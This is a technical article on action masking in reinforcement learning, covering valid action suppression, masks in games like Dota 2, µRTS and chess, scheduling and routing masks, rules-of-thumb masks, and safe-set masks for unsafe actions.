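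### How far the result extends

The experiment covers one simple task with four runs per setting, and averages over four runs can mislead. An average of exactly 30 for a penalty of 0.1 on the 4×4 map could mean that three runs reached 40 and one earned nothing. The mask covered only two of the eight parts of an action, so masked agents could still choose an invalid direction, for example. A complete mask might have done better. The experiment tested penalised agents with four penalty sizes but only one entropy bonus and one learning rate. A different combination might have narrowed the gap, although closing it would mean raising the return from 1 to 40.

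*Gym-μRTS* (2021) extended the work to the full game, in which agents also build armies and fight. Its agents received a complete mask, and the paper ranks masking among the most important additions it tested.

The evidence from StarCraft II is more mixed. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained agents with and without a mask on small StarCraft II tasks, and found masking crucial for learning in one of them, BuildMarines. *Gym-μRTS* suggests that masking makes a smaller difference in StarCraft II because the standard software masks only the type of action, so an agent can still choose an invalid target for a valid action type.

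### How learning in one state can suppress an action in another

Zabounidis and colleagues propose another reason why training without a mask goes wrong, which they call *valid action suppression*. In their example, a corridor ends at a staircase. The agent must choose "descend" there to reach its goal, but "descend" is invalid everywhere else. At first, the agent sees only the corridor, where moving right helps. The updates therefore raise the score of "right" and lower the scores of the other actions, including "descend".

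Penalising "descend" where it is invalid also lowers its score at the staircase, because the network uses the same parameters in every state. When the agent first reaches the staircase, it is therefore unlikely to try the action it needs. The effect is strongest for actions that are rarely valid, because the agent spends most of its time in states where they are invalid.

To analyse this, Zabounidis and colleagues assume that a list of numbers φ(s), the *features*, describes each state, and that each logit is a weighted sum of them:

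l_a(s) = φ(s) · w_a

In a neural network, φ(s) corresponds to the activations of the last hidden layer. The weights w_a belong to action a and are the same in every state. Suppose that a is invalid in every state the agent has visited, and that s* is an unvisited state where a is valid. The theorem has two conditions:

- *Dominance*: in every visited state, the invalid action has a lower Q-value than the best valid action.
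- *Alignment*: the features of s* overlap with those of the visited states, in the sense that the dot product in the next formula is positive.

Each update with step size η then lowers the logit of a at s* by

κ = η φ(s*) · E[ π(a|s) |A(s,a)| φ(s) ]

where the average is over visited states. Let K_T be the sum of these reductions over T updates and n the number of actions, all equally likely at the start. The probability of the action at s* is then bounded by

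π_T(a|s*) ≤ e^(−K_T) / n

The bound follows from the softmax formula. The logit of a has fallen by K_T, which gives the numerator. In the denominator, the changes to all n logits add up to zero, because advantages average to zero under the policy. The exponential function curves upwards, so the sum of the exponentials is at least n, its value when no logit has changed. With 43 actions, for example, the probability starts at 0.023, and a K_T of 5 reduces it to at most 0.00016.

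An example with invented numbers for the corridor shows how much a mask can help. The agent has four actions (left, right, wait and descend), and their logits all start at 0. Suppose that training in the corridor without a mask raises the logit of "right" by 3 and lowers the other three by 1 each. If the staircase has the same features, the logits change equally there, and the probability of "descend" falls from 0.25 to 0.017. With a mask, "descend" gets no gradient in the corridor, so its logit stays at 0. If "right" again rises by 3, "left" and "wait" fall by 1.5 each, and the probability of "descend" at the staircase is 0.046.

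That is higher but still low, because the mask protects only the logit of "descend" and doesn't stop "right" from taking probability from it. If the staircase stands against a wall, the mask also removes "right" there, and the probability of "descend" rises to 0.69. An agent without a mask would walk into the wall 95% of the time.

### Gaps in the theorem

The proof needs a stronger assumption than dominance. Zabounidis and colleagues argue that an invalid action must have a negative advantage if the best valid action is worth more, but one inequality in this step is reversed. An action's advantage depends on the average action, not the best one. Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability among an invalid action worth 0, a good move worth 1 and a step into lava worth −10. The average is −3, so the invalid action has an advantage of +3, and the update makes it more likely. The theorem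 holds if the invalid action is worse than average in the visited states, which becomes more plausible as the agent learns to avoid bad moves.

A penalty also makes this assumption more plausible. In the lava example, a penalty of 5 would change the invalid action's advantage from +3 to −0.33. More generally, a larger penalty increases |A(s,a)| for actions that are already below average, and κ grows with it. If the theorem's other assumptions hold, a penalty that helps an agent learn faster which actions are invalid in familiar states will also suppress those actions faster in unfamiliar ones. This could have contributed to the failures in µRTS, where a position becomes valid only when the worker stands on it, but the experiment did not measure suppression.

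Zabounidis and colleagues also write that suppression grows exponentially with the number of training steps, but the bound is exponential in K_T, a different quantity. Each κ contains π(a|s), the probability of the action in visited states, so the reductions shrink as the agent stops choosing the action. In the simplest case, s* has the same features as the visited states, the advantage is constant, and only this action's logit changes. The probability then falls roughly in proportion to 1/T, which is much slower than exponential decay, though the action can still become very rare over millions of steps.

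An entropy bonus can limit the damage. In visited states, the bonus eventually outweighs the negative advantage once an action becomes rare enough, and shared parameters can carry some of this protection to s*. Zabounidis and colleagues derive a minimum probability for the action at s*:

exp( −r_max / (β(1 − γ)) )

Here r_max is the largest reward and β is the weight of the bonus. Their argument requires the bonus to act at s*, but the agent has not visited s* and gets no update from it. Even if the minimum holds, it is too small to matter. It is e^(−10,000) for a largest reward of 1 and β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the values they used for two of their networks. A larger β would raise the minimum but would also make the agent spread probability over invalid or useless actions. A mask avoids this trade-off because it excludes the invalid actions in each state, so an entropy bonus cannot replace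 it.

### Does suppression happen in deep networks?

Zabounidis and colleagues looked for suppression in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, and in a corridor task from MiniHack with 11 actions. They used three kinds of network and four random seeds. In Craftax, "descend" is valid only when the agent stands on a ladder and has killed at least eight monsters on that floor. Without a mask, its probability in states where it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million steps. In MiniHack, the probability of opening a door when the agent was next to a closed one fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. With a mask, both probabilities stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

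These results are good evidence that suppression occurs in deep networks. The share of valid actions chosen early in training is less informative. Agents without a mask chose valid actions in fewer than 15% of steps, but an agent choosing at random would do about the same, because only 12% to 19% of Craftax's actions are valid in a typical state.

Suppression had a smaller effect on the final results. The table shows the average return after training in Craftax and in Craftax-Classic, a simpler version with 17 actions.

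| Network | Craftax, no mask | Craftax, mask | Classic, no mask | Classic, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 26.9 | 30.4 | 19.2 | 19.3 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| Hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 | 19.2 | 18.9 |

Masking raised the return in Craftax by 13% for the feedforward network and by 4% for the other two. In the Classic version, the differences were small, and the hybrid network did slightly better without a mask. In the MiniHack corridor, the final returns were about equal, but masking saved training time. The recurrent network reached a return of 1 after 16% of training with a mask and 29% without one.

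The agents without a mask caught up because suppression is reversible. Once they visited ladders often enough, they learned that "descend" was useful there. Zabounidis and colleagues write that this delay takes up most of the training budget in tasks with rare rewards, but in their Craftax runs, 100 million steps were a tenth of the total. The delay would matter more in a shorter run, such as the 500,000 steps in µRTS.

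Craftax ignores invalid actions without penalty, so its results compare masking with ignoring invalid actions. The MiniHack task by default deducts 0.01 for an invalid action that doesn't use a turn, so it is closer to a test of penalties.

The theorem assumes that the features stay fixed, whereas a deep network changes its features as it learns. To check the alignment condition, Zabounidis and colleagues measured the correlation between a network's activations in states where an action was valid and in states where it was not. The correlation was mostly between 0.4 and 0.8, which they take as confirmation that the bound is tight in practice. But it shows at most that shared features could spread the suppression. Testing whether the bound is tight would require calculating K_T for a real network and comparing e^(−K_T)/n with the measured probabilities. The condition also uses a dot product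 rather than a correlation. If the last hidden layer outputs only zeros and positive numbers, as in many networks, the dot product can never be negative, so the condition holds almost automatically.

Another Craftax run supports the role of features more directly. Zabounidis and colleagues trained an agent without a mask but added a classifier that predicts which actions are valid. The probability of "descend" fell below 0.001 in the first 100 million steps. It then recovered to above 0.1 between about 125 and 150 million steps, while the correlation dropped from about 0.75 to 0.3. The timing fits the theory, since separate features would stop what the agent learns in the corridor from affecting what it does at the staircase. But the timing doesn't show which change caused the other, because more visits to ladders would produce both.

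The theory also gives a reason to be careful with methods that push invalid logits down directly. The job-shop paper proposes adding a training-loss term proportional to the total probability of invalid actions. This term acts on every invalid action in a visited state at once, so the agent does not have to try each one. But shared parameters could carry its effect to states where those actions are valid, as they do with a reward penalty. Naive masking carries the same risk because its extra term lowers invalid logits when returns are positive.

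### Where masks bring little or do worse

Masks bring little benefit when the agent has few invalid actions to avoid. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* compared masks with a penalty of 10 in a paint-shop problem where the aim is to reduce colour changes. With a buffer of two lanes holding two cars each, the agent has only four actions, and the masks made almost no difference. With eight lanes holding eight cars each, the agent that used all the masks caused about half as many colour changes as the agent without any. Those masks also enforced rules of thumb about which valid actions to choose, so the gain does not come from removing invalid actions alone.

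In the same study, the penalised agent needed 500,000 steps to earn a positive reward in a medium-sized buffer, while the agent with only the invalid-action mask earned one from the first episode. This comparison exaggerates the difference in learning because valid actions earn 0 or 1 in this problem, so an agent that cannot choose an invalid action can never have a negative total. The number of colour changes is a fairer measure because it does not include the penalties.

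A mask can also do harm by removing useful actions. In an inventory problem from the same study, every order size was possible, but the masks restricted the agent to orders suggested by a standard rule. When a lost sale cost the same as storing an item for one period and delivery times varied, the agent had an average cost of 3.27 without a mask, against 3.56 and 3.79 with two masks. When a lost sale cost four times as much, both masks did better than no mask because the rule was closer to the best policy.

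*Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) found a similar effect in Walker2D, a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, where masking kept the robot's actions within a power limit. An agent with no mask and no power limit learned slightly more slowly than an agent with one type of mask, but ended with a slightly higher reward. Only 0.05% of the unmasked agent's actions would have met the limit. Its reward varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,238 around an average of 2,178, so the small advantage is weak evidence. Neither this result nor the inventory result shows a penalty beating a mask, because the unmasked agents weren't penalised for the actions the mask removed.

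Kristensen and Burelli (2020), in *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games*, report a failure with a mask that removed only invalid moves. They trained agents to play Lily's Garden, a tile-matching game with 117 possible actions. With the mask, the agent learned quickly, but training later failed, and the agent did worse than random play when tested without the mask. They describe applying the mask when the agent samples an action. If the update used the unmasked probabilities, this was naive masking, which might explain the instability. They also tried giving the mask to the network as an extra input while leaving all moves available. This gives the agent information about which moves are valid, but it still has to learn to avoid the invalid ones.

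A penalty can also be more practical when the agent's action is text. In the chess study *VAM*, a language model writes its move, and a program checks the finished move against the list of allowed ones. The reward can use the result directly, so the training method doesn't need access to the probabilities of individual tokens.

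## How do game-playing and scheduling agents build their masks?

Most masks in games and scheduling come from rules that a program already has to enforce. A chess program can list the legal moves in any position, and a factory simulator tracks which machines are free, so the designer only has to turn that information into ones and zeros. The task is harder when an action has several parts, because the valid values for one part may depend on the value chosen for another. Many designers also use rules of thumb to mask valid actions that seem unpromising, which can remove the best action.

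### Masks from the rules of a game

OpenAI Five was a system for playing Dota 2, a game between two teams of five heroes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that each action consists of a primary action, such as attacking or casting a spell, and three parameters: a delay of 0 to 3 frames, a target chosen from 189 units, and a position chosen from the 81 points of a 9×9 grid. With up to 30 primary actions, there are up to 30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080 combinations.

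OpenAI's programmers wrote simple filters for many of the primary actions. A filter checks, for example, whether a valid target is nearby or a spell is still recharging. In the system's games against OG, a professional team, an average of 8.1 primary actions were available at each step.

These filters in OpenAI Five do not cover the parameters, so the agent can choose to attack and then pick a unit it cannot attack, in which case the game does nothing. Most primary actions use only some of the parameters. Moving needs a delay and a position, which gives 324 versions, while attacking needs a delay and a target, which gives 756. One spell of the hero Sniper uses all three parameters and has 61,236 versions. These differences help explain why the average number of available actions ranged from 8,000 for some heroes to 80,000 for others.

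During training, OpenAI's code also "masks out" the parameters that the game ignored, because their gradients would be pure noise. This removes terms from the loss but does not restrict what the agent can choose.

PySC2, the StarCraft II software, imitates a human player's interface and masks only the type of action, such as selecting an area of the screen or sending the selected units to a point. *Gym-μRTS* reports a test of a similar partial mask in µRTS. Masking the action types alone made little difference, while masking the parameters as well improved play considerably. The paper predicts that StarCraft II agents would also benefit from a full mask. This is plausible, but the gain might differ because a StarCraft II worker keeps harvesting after a single order, whereas a µRTS worker needs an order for every step.

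### Legal moves inside a search

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses one fixed list of moves for each game. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes the chess list as every move a queen or a knight could make from each square. A queen can move up to seven squares in each of eight directions, and a knight has eight moves, which gives 64 moves per square and 4,096 entries for the board, not counting promotions to pieces other than a queen. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, and the program masks all the other entries.

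Before choosing a move, AlphaZero uses these probabilities to guide a *tree search*, which simulates many lines of play from the current position (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The search favours moves with a high probability, a high estimated value and few visits so far. A simulator applies the rules of the game throughout, so AlphaZero can mask illegal moves at every position in the tree.

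The network can also learn from the search which moves are illegal. It trains to match the share of visits v_a that the search gave to each move a, using the loss −Σ_a v_a log p_a, where p_a is the network's probability for the move. Each update changes a move's logit in proportion to v_a − p_a. An illegal move gets no visits, so its logit falls in proportion to its current probability, as long as the code computes the loss before masking. In the tic-tac-toe example, where the network gave the occupied centre a probability of 0.43, this update would lower the centre's logit, whereas a policy gradient computed with the mask would not change it.

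MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, has no simulator of the game and instead uses a neural network to predict what follows each move. Below the root of its search tree, each position is a list of numbers rather than a board, so MuZero can't check moves against the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains that MuZero masks illegal moves only at the root, which is the real position on the board. According to the paper, it needs no mask below the root because the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games.

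The network learns imperfectly. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) translated positions in MuZero's search trees back into boards for Gomoku, a game of five in a row. Some lines of play put a stone on an occupied point or continued after the game had ended. The share of positions beyond the end of the game rose in the last few moves and in larger searches, because few valid moves were left to explore.

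Such positions use up part of the search, but the mask at the root still guarantees that MuZero plays a legal move. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, so a program can play at a superhuman level without masks inside its search. But the comparison does not measure how much those masks would have helped, because MuZero also replaced AlphaZero's simulator with a learned model.

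### Actions made of several parts

Listing every possible action is practical for chess but not for µRTS. Huang and Ontañón count 6 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 6 × (hw)² = 9216(hw)² combinations of the eight parts of an action, where h and w are the height and width of the map. On a 24×24 map, that is about 3.06 billion combinations, and a network cannot reasonably produce a logit for each.

If the network scores each part of an action separately, the numbers of options are added instead of multiplied. Huang and Ontañón give the total as 2hw + 36, or 1,188 logits on the 24×24 map. The factors in their product add up to 2hw + 28, but their description of the network confirms that it has 1,188 outputs.

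The drawback is that separate masks can let invalid combinations through. Suppose a player has a worker that can move or harvest and a base that can only produce new units:

| Unit | Move | Harvest | Produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | valid | valid | invalid |
| Base | invalid | invalid | valid |

The mask for units has to allow both the worker and the base, since each has a valid action. The mask for action types has to allow all three types, since each is valid for one of the units. Together, the masks allow six combinations, but only three are valid. An agent choosing uniformly at random among the six would pick an invalid combination half the time.

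Stricter masks do not solve this, because removing "produce" would leave the base with nothing to do, and removing "harvest" would stop the worker from harvesting. Two separate masks m₁ and m₂ allow a unit u and an action type t whenever m₁(u) × m₂(t) = 1. They therefore allow every pairing of a permitted unit with a permitted action type, even though often only some of those pairings are valid.

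Choosing the parts in sequence avoids the problem. The agent first chooses a unit, and the program then builds the mask for action types from what that unit can do:

π′(u, t | s) = π′(u | s) × π′(t | s, u)

If the agent chooses the base, the second mask allows only "produce". The policy gradient stays correct because the second mask depends on the state and the chosen unit, not on the network's parameters, and the unit becomes part of the state for the second choice. The training code has to store both masks, since a different unit would have led to a different second mask.

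When the program builds the first mask, it should also check that each unit it allows has at least one complete valid action. Otherwise, the agent could choose a unit and then have an empty mask at the second choice.

The order of the choices affects exploration early in training. With all logits equal, the agent in the example picks the worker half the time, so moving and harvesting each have a probability of 0.25 and producing has 0.5. A single mask over the three valid combinations would give each one a probability of one third. Training can correct the imbalance, but at first a unit with many options will try each of them less often than a unit with few.

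*Gym-μRTS* uses this sequence in a method called Unit Action Simulation. After the agent chooses a unit, the code gets a 78-entry mask from the game, covering the unit's action types and their parameters. The agent can choose the type and parameters together because most parameters belong to a single type. If it chooses "move", the game uses the move direction and ignores the harvest direction. Only "produce" uses two parameters, a direction and a kind of unit. Separate masks for these two are enough if every kind of unit the player can produce can be placed on every free neighbouring square.

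Units can also conflict with each other, because a player in µRTS commands all of them at once. Two workers may each be able to enter the same empty square, but not at the same time. Unit Action Simulation simulates the game after each order, so the second worker's mask can reflect the first worker's move. When every unit has an order, the code discards the simulated states and sends all the orders to the real game.

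*Gym-μRTS* also tests an alternative called Gridnet, which supplies all the masks at the start and chooses an action for every square of the map in one step. This is faster for a player with many units. But masks built before any unit has an order cannot rule out conflicts between the orders, so the game has to resolve them.

### Masks for scheduling and routing

In a *job shop*, each job consists of operations in a fixed order, and each operation needs a particular machine. The usual aim is to minimise the *makespan*, the time at which the last job finishes. If each of the agent's actions starts an operation, the mask removes any operation whose predecessor is unfinished or whose machine is busy or broken. The program must rebuild the mask after every event, since an operation can become available when a machine finishes another operation or returns from repair.

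In vehicle routing, the agent chooses where a vehicle should go next. The mask removes customers the vehicle has already visited and customers whose orders no longer fit in it. Suppose a van can carry 10 crates and has to deliver 6 to customer A, 5 to B and 4 to C. If it visits A first, the mask changes as follows:

| Van's position | Crates left in the van | A | B | C | Depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
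| Depot | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Depot, after reloading | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the van visits A, the mask removes A because it has received its delivery, and B because the van has too few crates left. B becomes available again once the van has reloaded. The zeros in the depot column prevent a van already at the depot from staying there. Staying is possible but gains nothing, and an untrained agent might otherwise waste many steps waiting there.

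Deadlines make it harder to build a correct mask. Suppose it is 9:00 and the van is 30 minutes away from both customers A and B, who are 40 minutes apart. A accepts deliveries until 9:30 and B until 10:30. A mask that checks only the next trip allows both. But if the agent goes to B first, it cannot reach A before 10:10, 40 minutes after A's deadline. A complete mask would have to remove B at 9:00 even though the van can get there in time.

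To do this in general, the program has to check whether each choice leaves a way to meet all the remaining deadlines. With many customers, that can be as hard as the routing problem itself, so a designer may have to use a partial check or allow late deliveries with a penalty.

### A job shop with random arrivals and breakdowns

*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, a study from January 2026, derives its mask from a *Petri net*, a diagram in which tokens move between places through gates called transitions. Each token represents an operation, and its "colour" records which machine the operation needs. A transition can operate only if the places leading to it hold tokens and a *guard function*, which returns one or zero, allows it. The guard functions supply the mask, so the designer doesn't have to write the rules a second time.

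The agent chooses which job's next operation to release. The operation joins a queue for its machine, which starts work automatically as soon as it is free. The agent learns with a version of PPO that supports masks, and its only reward is the negative makespan, which it receives at the end.

The model treats machine breakdowns and arrivals as random. Machines fail at times drawn from a Weibull distribution, which can represent wear by making failure more likely as a machine ages. A breakdown pauses the current operation until the machine is repaired. In one schedule, an operation with 14 time steps of work takes 18 because its machine is down for four. The gaps between arrivals follow a Gamma distribution, which can produce either clustered or steady arrivals.

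The study proposes a different method for each kind of restriction. For breakdowns, it uses an ordinary mask, because a breakdown is an outside event that gives the agent no lasting rule to learn. For the permanent rules in the guard functions, it proposes the extra loss term described in the previous section, so that the agent might eventually manage without a mask. But the study compares masking only with no masking, not with the loss term.

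The main experiments compare the trained agent with 12 *dispatching rules*, such as choosing the job that arrived first or the one with the shortest next operation. The rules select from the same list of valid actions as the agent, so the results measure how well the agent chooses, not how much the mask helps. For each problem, the experiments tested every method on the same 100 sets of random events.

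On 20 small problems with breakdowns, the agent's average makespan was 84.8, compared with 87.5 for the average rule. It matched or beat the best rule on 19 of the 20. The next table shows the average makespans on larger problems, also with breakdowns.

| Jobs × machines | Average of the rules | Best rule for that size | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 1,580 | 1,562 | 1,545 |
| 20 × 15 | 1,829 | 1,803 | 1,797 |
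| 20 × 20 | 2,140 | 2,115 | 2,114 |
| 30 × 15 | 2,308 | 2,301 | 2,296 |
| 30 × 20 | 2,717 | 2,695 | 2,691 |
| 50 × 15 | 3,659 | 3,575 | 3,627 |
| 50 × 20 | 3,693 | 3,677 | 3,651 |
| 100 × 20 | 6,321 | 6,268 | 6,297 |

The agent beat the average rule at every size, by 1.1% overall. Its advantage shrank from 2.2% on the smallest of these problems to 0.4% on the largest, although the study concludes that the improvement is particularly notable on larger problems. The agent also beat the best rule for each size at six of the eight sizes, but by at most 26 time steps, and the study gives a 95% confidence interval of around 27 steps. This comparison is demanding because a planner would not know in advance which rule is best for each size. The rule with the best overall average had a makespan of 3,023, which is 0.7% longer than the agent's 3,002.

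The study tested random arrivals combined with breakdowns only on small problems with four machines. The agent's makespan was about 2% lower than the rules' on average and up to 8% lower on some problems.

### When the mask contains a rule of thumb

The masks described so far mostly remove infeasible actions. This cannot make the best possible schedule worse, since no schedule could have included those actions. A mask can also enforce a rule of thumb, such as "never leave a machine idle when a job is waiting". The actions this removes are valid but forbidden, and one of them may be the best choice.

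Suppose one machine has to process two jobs without interrupting either. Job A arrives at time 0, takes 10 hours and has a weight of 1. Job B arrives at time 1, takes 1 hour and has a weight of 10. The aim is to minimise the *weighted completion time*, the sum of each job's finishing time multiplied by its weight.

| Schedule | A finishes | B finishes | Weighted completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
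| Start A at once | 10 | 11 | 1 × 10 + 10 × 11 = 120 |
| Wait for B | 12 | 2 | 1 × 12 + 10 × 2 = 32 |

At time 0, the agent's list contains "start A", "start B" and "wait". A feasibility mask removes "start B" because B has not arrived. A mask that forbids idling also removes "wait", leaving only "start A". The agent then chooses "start A" with probability one, whatever its logits are, so training cannot bring the result below 120.

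Waiting can be right even when B is unlikely to arrive. Suppose B arrives at time 1 with probability p and otherwise never comes. Starting A at once gives an expected result of 10 + 110p. Waiting gives 32 if B arrives and 11 if it doesn't, for an expected result of 11 + 21p. Waiting is better whenever p is above 1/89, or about 1.1%.

The rule does no harm on a single machine if all the jobs are available from the start, because waiting would only delay them. In a job shop, it can exclude the best schedule even then, because a machine may have an unimportant operation ready while an urgent one is about to arrive from another machine. A designer can also impose the rule by accident, by leaving "wait" off the list of actions.

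Game designers use rules of thumb too. *R2D-RL* (2026), a training environment for simulated robot football, gives each player a 19-entry mask. Part of the mask marks which actions are possible, but when shooting is available, the mask removes every other action. An agent trained with it cannot learn to pass up a shot and give the ball to a teammate who has a better chance of scoring.

*Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* studies such rules systematically, distinguishing those that are provably optimal in certain states from those that are merely reasonable. In the paint-shop problem, Stappert and colleagues describe it as provably optimal to retrieve a car whenever its colour matches the current paint. If the proof holds, enforcing that rule does not worsen the best result the agent can achieve. They could not prove the same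 for "greedy storage", which puts an arriving car behind one of the same colour.

Two reasonable masks can contradict each other. In one example from Stappert and colleagues, the retrieval rule allows only retrieving from lanes 1 and 2, while greedy storage allows only storing in those lanes, so no action satisfies both. They therefore rank the masks, and a lower-ranked mask applies only when the higher-ranked one removes nothing. They always combine the result with the mask for invalid actions.

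The strongest case for a rule of thumb comes from their experiment on electricity use. An agent can switch off a company's air conditioning for 15 minutes at a time, up to three times a day. At the end of the day, it receives a reward of 1 if the load stayed below a limit of 1.24 whenever the air conditioning was on, and −1 otherwise. The mask lets the agent switch it off only if the forecast load for the next period is above a threshold. The table shows the share of days on which the trained agent succeeded, for different thresholds and sizes of forecast error.

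| Standard deviation of the forecast error | No mask | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 1.00 | Threshold 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 46% | 74% | 85% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 23% | 31% | 61% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 17% | 23% | 48% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 34% |

Without a mask, the agent never succeeded, even with perfect forecasts. This is probably because an untrained agent switches off about half the time, so it uses up its three chances within the first hour and a half on average. It then fails every day and gets the same reward of −1, which gives it nothing to learn from. Thresholds of 0.20 to 0.60 didn't help either.

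The strictest mask sometimes forbids the right action. Suppose the true load will be 1.30, which is over the limit, and the forecast error has a standard deviation of 0.40. The forecast will then be below 1.20 about 40% of the time, and the mask will stop the agent from switching off. Yet this mask gave the best results at that error size too, so the help it gave during training must have outweighed the mistakes it forced. The study does not report how well the rule would do without a trained agent, so some of the success may come from the threshold alone.

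In the same study's inventory problem from the previous section, the agent can order any multiple of 10 items from 0 to 100. The masks are based on the standard rule of ordering enough to bring the stock, including items already on order, up to a fixed level. One mask allows only orders within 10 items of that amount, and another allows only orders of at least that amount. If the level is 18 and 5 items are in stock or on order, the rule gives an order of 13, so the first mask allows 10 or 20 and the second allows 20 or more.

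With fixed delivery times, the masks again helped only when lost sales were expensive. They raised the average cost from 2.11 to 2.19 and 2.20 when a lost sale was cheap, and lowered it from 5.33 to 5.06 and 5.16 when a lost sale cost four times as much. But the differences are only 3% to 5%, and the study trained one agent per setting, so chance in training could account for part of them.

A designer can start with a rule of thumb and remove it later. In OpenAI Five, scripts rather than the agent determined which items to buy and which abilities to improve. This is the strictest possible rule, because it leaves the agent only one option. OpenAI's developers believed the agent could play better if it made such decisions itself, but handing them over took engineering work and could disrupt training. When they let the agent decide when to use Buyback, which brings a dead hero back into the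 game, it at first used Buyback less well than the script had. The agent then adapted its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused Buyback, and its overall skill dropped. The developers solved this by giving the agent the choice in a small share of training games and gradually raising the share to 100%, slowing down if its skill fell.

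## How does masking an unsafe action differ from masking an invalid one?

An invalid action would have no effect if the agent tried it, whereas an unsafe action would work and do harm, either immediately or some steps later. Masking unsafe actions therefore takes more than knowing the current state, which is enough for masking invalid ones. It also requires a model of the environment to predict what could happen next, and someone must decide which outcomes to rule out.

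| | Invalid action | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Effect if the agent tries it | None, or an error | A real change that leads to harm |
| Who or what excludes it | The rules or physics of the environment | The designers, who choose which outcomes to rule out |
| How far ahead the mask must look | No further than the current state | Far enough to be sure that a safe way to continue remains |
| Cost of allowing it by mistake | Usually a wasted step | The harm itself |
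| Can excluding it lower the best achievable return? | Rarely | Often |

The rules of tic-tac-toe make marking an occupied square invalid, but a system's designers have to decide which actions count as unsafe. One carmaker might rule out only collisions, while another might also rule out passing within a metre of a cyclist. Their masks would differ in the same traffic, and each would be correct for its own specification.

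Environments usually enforce their own rules, so they provide a backup if a mask lets an invalid action through. An unsafe action has no such backup, because the environment carries it out. In both cases, the opposite mistake of masking a useful action prevents the agent from taking it.

Removing an invalid action almost never lowers the best achievable return. Zabounidis and colleagues argue that an invalid action is always strictly worse than some valid one because it cannot accomplish anything useful. But if the environment ignores an invalid action and still lets time pass, an agent can wait by walking into a wall. This may be its best choice when a monster is about to cross its path and it has no "wait" action.

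Masking an unsafe action often lowers the best return an agent can get, because the reward may not count the harm. For example, a delivery robot that gets more reward for arriving sooner might do best by running red lights. This is a problem for definitions that merge the two categories. Zabounidis and colleagues count unsafe actions as invalid, but their argument that invalid actions are always worse applies to unsafe ones only if the reward penalises the harm heavily enough. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* gives efficient exploration as the only purpose of masking either kind, but harm still has to be prevented after training, when the agent no longer needs to explore.

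### Why a one-step check is not enough

Suppose a cart is 5 cells from a wall and moving at speed 2. At each step, the agent lowers the speed by 1, keeps it or raises it by 1, and the cart then moves forward by its new speed. The cart cannot reverse. It can stop right beside the wall, with 0 cells left, but it crashes if it moves any further.

A one-step check removes only the actions that cause a crash on the next move. It would allow speeding up, since the cart would move 3 cells and have 2 left. But braking from speed 3 takes 3 cells, 2 on the first move and 1 on the second, so the cart would hit the wall even if it started braking immediately afterward.

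A two-step check would also fail, because the crash comes on the third move. Any fixed number of steps is too few if the cart is going fast enough.

A reliable mask needs to know the states from which the cart can still stop. Braking from speed v takes (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells, so a cart with d cells left can stop if

d ≥ v(v − 1)/2

The states that satisfy this condition form the *safe set*. If the agent chooses a new speed w, the cart moves w cells and must still be able to stop in the remaining d − w. This gives the condition for the mask:

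d ≥ w(w + 1)/2

New speeds of 1, 2 and 3 therefore need 1, 3 and 6 cells. With 5 cells left, the mask allows speeds 1 and 2 but not 3.

| Cells left | Speed | One-step check allows | Safe-set mask allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | slow down, keep speed, speed up | slow down, keep speed |
| 3 | 2 | slow down, keep speed, speed up | slow down, keep speed |
| 1 | 2 | slow down | slow down |
| 0 | 1 | slow down | slow down |
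| 0 | 0 | keep speed | keep speed |
| 2 | 3 | slow down | nothing |

The first five rows show the fastest safe approach to the wall. The last row shows the state the cart reaches if it speeds up from the state in the first row. The cart has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent a crash.

When the cart has stopped at the wall, the mask has a zero for an invalid action and a zero for an unsafe one. Slowing down is invalid because the cart cannot reverse, and speeding up is unsafe because the cart would hit the wall.

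A program can find the safe set without a formula for the braking distance. It starts with all the states in which the cart has not crashed, then removes those where every choice causes a crash, such as 0 cells left at speed 2. Next, it removes the states where every choice leads to a crash or to a state it has already removed, such as 2 cells left at speed 3. It repeats this step until it finds no more states to remove.

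A safety mask can also lower the best possible return. Suppose the agent in this example loses 1 point per step until the cart reaches the wall. Without a mask, the best policy is to speed up and crash on the second move, for a return of −2. With the mask, the cart needs at least three moves, so the best return is −3.

### What a guarantee requires

Krasowski and colleagues define these ideas for environments in general. Their *safety function* φ(s,a) is 1 if a program has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. It gives three nested sets of actions:

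A_φ(s) ⊆ A_s(s) ⊆ A

A contains all the actions, A_s(s) contains those that are safe in state s, and A_φ(s) contains those that the program has verified as safe. A_φ(s) may leave out some safe actions, but it must never include an unsafe one. Suppose the program for the cart approves only new speeds of 0 and 1. When the cart is moving at speed 2 with 5 cells left, A contains all three choices, A_s(s) contains slowing down and keeping speed, and A_φ(s) contains only slowing down.

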